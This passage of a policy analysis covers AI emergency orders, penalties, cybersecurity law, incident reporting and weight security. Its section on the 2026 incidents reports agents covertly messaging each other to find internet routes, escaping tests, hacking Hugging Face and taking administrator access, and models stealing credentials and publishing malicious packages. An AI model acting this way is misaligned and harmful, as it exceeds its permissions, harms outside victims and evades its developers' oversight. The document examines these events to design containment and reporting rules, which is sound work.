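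Nobody will know these numbers so exactly in an emergency. The attack may come before officials have proof, but if they act on a first report, a tester's mistake could lead them to suspend a harmless model that hospitals use to repair their own systems. Early action is easier to justify when the order is short and narrow, because a mistake then does less damage.

Political abuse is a separate danger, which better evidence doesn't prevent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would issue the order and choose any hearing officer. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule that official. Other agencies also have problems with independence. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force, according to Lau and colleagues. This doesn't show that the subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic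 were political, but companies that have fallen out with the White House will reasonably wonder whether they were.

Anthropic's approach protects developers best, because a judge hears the evidence before the government can act. It is also easier to reconcile with American free speech law. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, so going to court need not be slow. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. It is less clear whether a judge could understand a classified hacking test well enough to rule on it at such short notice.

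Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act alone for seven days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. In Heron's case, a judge would see the evidence by day 10 instead of some time after day 48. The government could still act on the first night, but an official with a bad motive would have to defend the order in court to keep it in force for more than a week.

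### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, including those in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. It can demand documents and information from the provider. If the answers are not enough, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and request access to the model or its source code to do so. It can then ask the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores these requests.

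The EU AI Act requires more evidence for some measures than for others. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to make changes, the Commission can make the offer binding. These provisions give the EU a power to require corrections that the July FRONTIER Act lacks.

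The European system is less suited to an emergency. These articles set no timetable like the American bill's 45 and 90 days. The power to restrict or withdraw a model also concerns its availability on the market, so the Commission probably could not use it to stop training or purely internal use.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc adds that the Commission had asked whether the models hit any EU-based organisations.

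A formal investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but the companies can invoke the Act's research exemption. They may also argue that a penalty would be retroactive, because both disclosed their break-ins in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. That argument would be weaker if the Commission found that the same poor risk assessment had continued after 2 August.

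The companies also risk fines over their replies to the October requests, because the Commission can fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request under the Act. A company could therefore win the argument about research and still be fined for its reply.

### Whether the penalties would deter anyone

The table shows how much the largest penalties would cost a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $137 million a day.

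| Breach | Maximum penalty | Size compared with revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Operating without registration under the July FRONTIER Act | $10,000 a day | 0.007% of daily revenue |
| Breaking the same bill's reporting or verification rules | $1 million a day per violation | 0.7% of daily revenue |
| Having no kill switch under the AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day | 1.5% of daily revenue |
| Disobeying a FRONTIER Act emergency order | $10 million a day per violation | 7% of daily revenue |
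| Disobeying a shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million a day | 15% of daily revenue |
| Breaking the EU's rules for general-purpose models | 3% of yearly turnover, or $1.5 billion | About 11 days' revenue |

At $1 million a day, the company would have to break the rule for more than four years before the penalty reached the European maximum. State penalties are small too. Illinois's frontier bill would penalise a developer $3 million for failing to get its annual outside audit, according to Airia, a software vendor. The company has that much revenue in about half an hour.

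A fine also has to outweigh what the company gains, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. Suppose the company earns an extra $500 million by skipping a month of safety tests and launching before a rival. If there is a one-in-four chance that officials find out, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to make the decision unprofitable:

$500 million ÷ 0.25 = $2 billion

Thirty days at $1 million a day comes to $30 million, so the expected penalty is only $7.5 million. Even the EU maximum raises it only to $375 million. But if better audits and whistleblower protection raised the chance of detection to one in two, a $1 billion fine, which is within the EU limit, would be enough to deter the breach. A legislature can therefore strengthen deterrence by paying for inspectors as well as by raising fines. It could also let courts take away whatever the company earned from the breach.

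Disobeying an emergency order could be profitable too. If the suspended model brings in a tenth of the company's revenue, it earns $13.7 million a day before costs, more than the $10 million daily penalty. The penalty applies "per violation", which might multiply it if each customer counted separately, but the bill doesn't define a violation beyond treating each day as a new one. A court injunction is the stronger threat. The bill requires a judge to order compliance once the government shows a breach, and a company that defies the judge risks escalating fines for contempt.

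Flat penalties hit small developers hardest. Basing the penalty on a percentage of turnover avoids this, but it sets a very low maximum for a rich laboratory with few customers and almost no turnover. Plover's laboratory, with $30 million of revenue over three years, would face a maximum of about $300,000 at 3% of one year's turnover. The EU avoids this by setting the maximum at 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher. A drafter could also base the percentage on AI spending, which for that laboratory averages $1 billion a year.

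A penalty also needs a rule to enforce, and a developer that promises little in its own safety framework can easily keep those promises. A coalition of campaign groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government instead of by companies, in a September letter published by ARI (2026).

### Who may sue

The July FRONTIER Act would let the US attorney general sue for penalties and injunctions. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports could do the same for breaches of the reporting and verification rules. They could therefore enforce those rules even if a federal administration friendly with a developer preferred not to. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, which may change who brings cases.

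The US attorney general could still take over a state's case by suing over the same violations. The state's case would then stop until the federal one ends, and would resume only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to the defendant could therefore end the state's case by filing a weak case of its own and accepting a small settlement in a binding judgment. Congress could prevent this by letting the state object to a settlement before a judge approves it. Only the US attorney general could enforce an emergency order, which makes sense because 50 states might otherwise interpret the same order differently.

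The bill creates no right for victims to sue a developer, so they would have to rely on ordinary law. They would need to prove that the model caused their loss and, in most cases, that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the company holds the records. In October a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make such claims easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Damages rise with the harm, unlike a fixed daily fine, and victims don't depend on a politician to bring the case. But lawsuits come after the disaster, and no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar one. Compulsory insurance would help pay for smaller disasters and give insurers a reason to check safeguards.

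### Criminal liability

An executive has to serve a prison sentence personally, while a large company can treat a fine as a cost of business. Under the July FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, or wilfully directed someone else to violate one, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If Heron's chief executive told engineers to keep serving customers under another product name, prosecutors could charge the chief executive as well as the company.

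The bill limits this offence to emergency orders. A developer that knowingly published a false safety report would face only civil penalties under the bill, though lying to a federal agency is a crime under other US law. Criminalising ordinary mistakes would be unwise, because engineers who feared prosecution would write down less and tell assessors less. A narrow offence of knowingly concealing a dangerous test result from the regulator would be easier to justify.

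Even the emergency offence requires clear orders. Suppose the Secretary suspends "use of Heron" and an engineer runs it in a sealed environment to find the flaw. The engineer may be breaking the order while trying to meet the conditions for lifting it. The order should specify which repairs and tests the developer may continue, and name an official who can answer questions at night.

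## Joining the regime to cybersecurity law and incident reporting

An AI safety law will overlap with the cybersecurity laws most countries already have. These laws do four main things: they make companies secure their systems, get software flaws fixed, require companies to report break-ins, and punish the people who break in.

This works reasonably well against attackers who use AI. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described one such attack, on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, to a Senate subcommittee (Yuqing Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). An AI system directed the attacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

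Cybersecurity law does much less when a model causes harm without anyone hacking anything. Suppose a power company gives Heron a login to its control network and asks it to do routine maintenance, and Heron shuts down the grid. The table compares that accident with a theft of Heron's weights.

| What cybersecurity law does | A thief steals Heron's weights | Heron shuts down a customer's grid during maintenance |
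|---|---|---|
| Makes companies secure their systems | Can cover the developer's servers | Covers the power company's network, which let in an authorised user |
| Gets flaws fixed | Covers the software flaw the thief used | Covers faulty code, but Heron learned this behaviour in training |
| Requires reports | May require one from the developer | May require the power company to report the blackout, but not the developer to explain it |
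| Punishes intrusion | The thief committed a crime | Nobody broke in |

An AI law has to deal with the accident in the last column. For the theft, it can rely partly on existing law.

### What each law covers

| Law or standard | What it adds for an AI developer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Protect systemic-risk models and the equipment they run on, and report serious incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
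| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Sell secure software and devices, and report attacks on them | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Secure important services, such as power and cloud computing, and report significant incidents | National laws were due in October 2024, and many were late |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Avoid intentional access to other people's computers without permission | In force since 1986 |
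| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | Passed in 2022, but the duties depend on a final rule that missed its October 2025 deadline |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Secure large data centres and report incidents within 24 and 72 hours | Introduced in November 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Follow 13 principles for securing AI, from design to retirement | Voluntary European standard, announced in January 2026 |
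| NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI | Secure AI, use it for defence and resist attacks that use it | Voluntary guidance, with a preliminary draft in December 2025 |

One company can fall under all three EU laws. The AI Act covers Heron's developer because the company trains a systemic-risk model. If it also sells an app that customers install, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the app, and if it rents out computing, NIS2 covers it as a cloud provider. It is less clear whether selling access to a hosted model makes it a cloud provider, since it could argue that it sells answers and not computing.

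The Cyber Resilience Act reduces some of this duplication. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, such as hiring software, meeting that Act's security requirements generally counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. No similar provision covers general-purpose models like Heron.

The British bill would cover a large data centre that housed Heron, but it does not regulate what a model does. The ETSI and NIST documents have the same limit. They give legislators a ready-made list of precautions for protecting an AI system, but a company could follow every one and still sell a model that shuts down power grids.

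### American computer-crime law and the clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and it specifically mentions "employing AI agents" to get data unlawfully. That clearly covers a criminal who sends an agent to steal from a bank, but it fits OpenAI's July incident poorly because there is no sign that anyone at the company meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that criminal statutes traditionally depend on proving human intent. He urged them to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof that it was careless, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

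The law firm Ropes & Gray points to another complication, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a police officer who was allowed to use a database did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by searching it for an improper purpose. Heron also had permission to use the control network, so its conduct there would probably not violate the Act even if a court treated Heron's actions as its developer's.

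A civil case may test the limits of state law. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". Ohm thinks existing laws may apply to the incident but would prefer a clear statute to years of confusing case law.

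The June order also directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that choose to join. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real and decide which to patch first. This could save a lot of work, because several companies using AI to scan the same program may all find the same flaw, and the people who maintain the program can fix only a limited number at once.

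The order limits the clearinghouse to software vulnerabilities. A sequence of requests that bypasses Heron's safeguards may not count as a vulnerability, though power companies would want to know about it just as urgently. Congress could add such bypasses to the clearinghouse's work, and it should protect the companies that report them. Ropes & Gray warns that a court could later order participants to hand over what they shared, and that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects only the information it covers. That law also lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so a permanent clearinghouse needs its own protections.

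### How the agents got out in 2026

OpenAI's agents left their test environment after weeks of warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal system that supplied software packages. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used this system as a message board and shared ways of reaching the internet. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that the company launched about 10,000 agents during the evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

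The table shows when OpenAI would have had to report under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, depending on when the company knew enough for the 72 hours to begin. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the 27 June alert.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | Report due if the clock started then |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Around the end of May |
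| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents moving through the network, but they let the evaluation continue | 30 June |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after the package system failed | 8 July |
| 19 July | A new alert led staff to start stopping the evaluation | 22 July |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack | 23 July |

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. A report based on any of the first three dates would have reached the government before then, and one based on either of the last two would have arrived more than a week after. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen activity on it in May. Under the bill, a court would have to decide whether the company had "learned" something that only one team knew. Congress should settle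 this by treating what anyone responsible for running or monitoring a test knows as known to the company.

Anthropic's models reached the internet more easily, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. The company had told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one model stole login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one.

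The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until its review in late July. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Senator Andy Kim's worry that many such incidents may never become public therefore seems justified. Nobody can report an incident they have not discovered, so a law needs to require monitoring as well as set a reporting deadline.

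Experts disagree about how much these events have to do with AI. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about AI going rogue steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. That argument is strongest for Anthropic's incidents, which a check of the internet connection would have prevented. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than a failure to give the models the right aims, though the models responded differently. The newest stopped once it realised that its target was real, while the oldest kept going. Klonick's argument is weaker for OpenAI's incidents, because the agents found new ways out after staff had rebuilt the package system and tightened its controls.

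### Containment language for the FRONTIER Act

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in August that the bill assumed developers would contain their models. He wanted to add explicit guidelines on how, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), and was looking for suggestions. The two companies' accounts suggest some rules for tests of dangerous abilities:

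1. Before the test, someone who did not design it checks every connection to the outside.
2. Agents that should work separately cannot leave messages where other agents can read them.
3. Staff monitor the test while it runs, and a named person has the authority to stop it.
4. Any sign of forbidden network access pauses the test until someone explains it in writing.
5. The same rules apply to contractors that run tests for the developer.

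The first rule would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. The fourth would have paused OpenAI's evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face. It would also cause false alarms, and a test with 10,000 agents might stop every day. Developers could reduce the disruption by pausing only the agents involved, if they can identify them.

Congress should put the basic rules in the statute and leave technical details to regulations, since agents will keep finding new ways to communicate. Containment also has to cover training, because OpenAI's agents first contacted each other during a training run.

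### Defining critical safety incidents and near misses

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model; and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

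California uses almost the same list, but under the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. New York's definition has the same condition, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article on the law.

| Event | FRONTIER Act, July text | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
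| A thief copies Heron's weights, and nobody has been hurt | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Agents leave a test and hack another company, and nobody has been hurt | Reportable if this is "loss of control" | Reportable only if the deception rule applies |
| Outsiders use a restricted model through a contractor's account | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| Staff stop agents just before they reach the internet | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |

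California's condition also undermines its emergency rule, which requires a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt, so the rule doesn't require a warning before the first injury.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem but doesn't define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace* takes the term to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. That fits OpenAI's agents naturally, but Anthropic could argue that its models never escaped its control, since they were carrying out the task it had given them and the connection was open. A better definition would cover any model that acts on a system its developer had not authorised it to reach, whatever the reason.

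The contractor example is based on a real case. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reported that a few people used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a vendor's system in April 2026, which did not require the weights. Such a breach is less serious than stealing the weights because the developer can close the account, but officials should still hear about it if the model is dangerous enough to restrict.

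A near miss is an event that could easily have become a critical safety incident but didn't, because a safeguard worked or the company was lucky. The 27 June alert would have been one if staff had stopped the evaluation. Aviation has a good precedent for encouraging reports of such events. Since 1976 American pilots have reported mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which can't punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. An AI law could offer similar protection for reported near misses.

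A definition should also specify what a report contains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists four items that New York requires: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. California requires the same four, so a company could use one form for both.

The public will learn less than officials. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report covers only incidents that the state has been told about and has reviewed, so it could be nearly empty even after a year of serious break-ins.

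### Protecting the weights

Most of the other protections in an AI law depend on keeping the weights secure. Someone who stole Heron's weights could remove its safeguards, and an emergency order would not reach the stolen copy.

The FRONTIER Act and California's law require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they protect weights, but they don't set a minimum level of security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report led by Sella Nevo, offers a scale that a regulator could use.

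| Security level | Should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

A law could tie the required security level to what a model can do. A model no more capable than one anyone can already download needs little protection beyond ordinary business security. Heron should need at least level 4, because a hostile state would have an obvious use for a model that can shut down power grids. RAND concluded that developers could not yet reach level 5 and would need government help to do so.

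One simple and useful measure is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold a model's weights. If Heron has a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, its weights take up two terabytes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them in 27 minutes. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from those servers to 10 megabits a second, copying them would take about 18 days, which would give staff much longer to notice. A thief could shorten that time by compressing the weights. The limit would still let through a great deal of text.

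Developers now also have to protect weights from their own models, so a security plan that counts only outsiders and human employees as possible thieves is incomplete. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says it has since isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and is further restricting access to weights in general.

Someone also has to check that the protections work. The FRONTIER Act would leave this to its auditors and licensed verifiers. Under a new California law, SB 813, the state will designate similar verifiers, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But people who are good at judging whether a model could help make a pathogen may know little about protecting a data centre.

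Financial regulation offers a better way to inspect security. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, important banks must let skilled testers attack their live systems at least every three years, using the methods of real attackers. An AI law could require the same test every year for developers at level 4 or above, with the national cybersecurity agency choosing or approving the testers. The testers should try to copy a harmless file of the same size as the weights, so that the test does not create another copy of the model.

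### Protecting people who test in good faith

Independent testers often find problems that companies miss, but they take legal risks. A researcher who tries to get dangerous answers from a chatbot may violate its terms of service and lose their account. One who looks for flaws in a developer's servers may commit a computer crime.

Existing legal protection for researchers is patchy. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but this does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for researchers who bypass technical locks to study bias and other harmful outputs in AI models. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no specific defence for researchers, though a minister said in December 2025 that the government was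 looking at creating one. Portugal adopted such a defence that month for researchers who do only what is necessary, report flaws promptly and delete any data they obtain.

An AI law could adopt Portugal's conditions and extend them to tests of a model's behaviour. It should protect testers from lawsuits and account bans as well as prosecution. Its rules for publishing findings need more care than those for ordinary software, because a company can often patch a program within weeks, but a method for getting pathogen instructions from an open-weight model may stay useful to attackers for years. A tester should report such a method to the developer and the government, and keep the details private if no fix is possible.

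Some criminals would claim to be testers, so the defence should fail for anyone who demanded money, kept stolen data or told nobody about the flaw until police arrived. Nor should it protect a developer whose own test breaks into someone else's system. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in good faith, but Hugging Face and the other victims had not agreed to take part.

### One theft, several reports

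Suppose that at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027, Heron's developer discovers that a thief has copied the model's weights and an unencrypted file of customers' email addresses and passwords. Nobody has yet been hurt. The developer has customers in California, New York and the EU, has its European office in Belgium, and has signed the EU's code of practice. It also rents out computing power, so NIS2 covers it as a cloud provider.

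| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, early warning | A significant incident, which can include theft of a cloud provider's trade secrets | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | 9 am, 2 March |
| NIS2, full notification | The same | The same | 9 am, 4 March |
| EU data protection law | Stolen personal data | Belgian Data Protection Authority | 9 am, 4 March |
| EU AI Act, under the code of practice | A serious security breach, including theft of weights | EU AI Office | 6 March |
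| New York data-breach law | Stolen email addresses and passwords | Customers, the state attorney general and two other agencies | 31 March |
| California data-breach law | The same, with a copy to officials if more than 500 residents are affected | Customers, then the state attorney general | 31 March, then up to 15 days later |
| NIS2, final report | A significant incident | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | 4 April |
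| New York RAISE Act | Theft of weights that causes death or injury | Department of Financial Services | None yet |
| California SB 53 | The same | Office of Emergency Services | None yet |

The developer has to tell both states about the passwords but not about the weights. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. If the thief used Heron to cause a fatal blackout on 20 March and the developer learned of the connection that day, its report would be due in New York on 23 March and in California on 4 April. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a company active there would have another law to check.

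Other reports could be due. The Cyber Resilience Act would apply if the thief had also tampered with an app the developer sells. The US law on critical infrastructure could require a report within 72 hours once its rule takes effect, if the rule covers the developer. A company listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors about a breach within four business days of deciding that it is material. If the FRONTIER Act were law and its reporting system were running, the developer would have to report to the Commerce Department by 9 am on 4 March.

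A single reporting point would take one report and forward it to every authority entitled to see it. In the first five days, the developer in the example must write one short warning and three full reports, each for a different authority. If the warning takes 5 hours of staff time and each full report takes 15 (invented figures), the total is 50 hours. With a single reporting point, the developer could write the warning, one full report and two three-hour supplements, one on personal data and one on the model. That would take 26 hours, leaving staff another 24 to look for the thief.

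The larger benefit of a single reporting point is that it would inform more of the people who need to know. At present, the EU AI Office would learn of the stolen weights by 6 March, but under the state AI laws, officials in California and New York would not be told until someone was killed or injured. A single point can forward only the reports that a law requires, so both states would also have to drop that condition.

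Parts of such a system already exist or have been proposed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under NIS2, data protection law and several other laws, but not the AI Act. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the Commerce Department. New York's AI office will be able to approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and California's law has a similar provision. If both states approved the same federal rules, a developer could satisfy both with one federal report.

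An AI law should also match the deadlines in NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, which both require a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The reporting point would attract attackers because it would hold details of many companies' weaknesses, so the first report should describe what happened without explaining how to repeat it. Investigators can get the technical details directly from the company.

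### Three ways to join the laws

Putting AI rules inside cybersecurity law is probably a legislature's quickest choice, because the agencies, reporting systems and inspection powers already exist. It would suit weight security and containment very well. But cybersecurity agencies mostly look for attackers and faulty software, and would have to learn how to assess a model that helps someone grow a pathogen. Adding AI to a cybersecurity statute also achieves little without specific duties, as Article 20 of China's Cybersecurity Law shows.

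Another choice is to give one agency responsibility for both fields. Companies would know whom to call, and the agency would see when a stolen model was connected to a wave of attacks on hospitals. Gaudette asked senators for something similar, a clearer federal point of contact for operators of essential services during an attack. But a company in the middle of a break-in needs to speak frankly to people who can help, and it may hold back if those people can also fine it. The US cybersecurity agency is also short of staff, so giving it another large job now could make it worse at both jobs.

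The third choice is a separate AI law that refers to cybersecurity law where the two overlap. This seems best, provided companies report incidents under both laws through one reporting point. The AI law would define incidents caused by a model's own behaviour, set containment rules and require stronger protection for the weights of more capable models. For ordinary server security, it would accept proof that the company meets the cybersecurity law, as the EU does for high-risk AI products. The cybersecurity agency would run the reporting point and send a team to help after a break-in, while the AI regulator would decide on penalties and restrictions.

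References between laws can go wrong when someone edits one of them. The July FRONTIER Act has this problem within a single bill. Its definitions are numbered from 1 to 22, but several clauses refer to them by letter, such as "subsection (l)" for the definition of a frontier model. A court could work out that this means definition 12, because *l* is the twelfth letter. It would have more trouble if Congress changed the definition of an incident in a cybersecurity statute and forgot that an AI law relied on the old one. The AI law should therefore state whether it adopts later changes to each definition it borrows.
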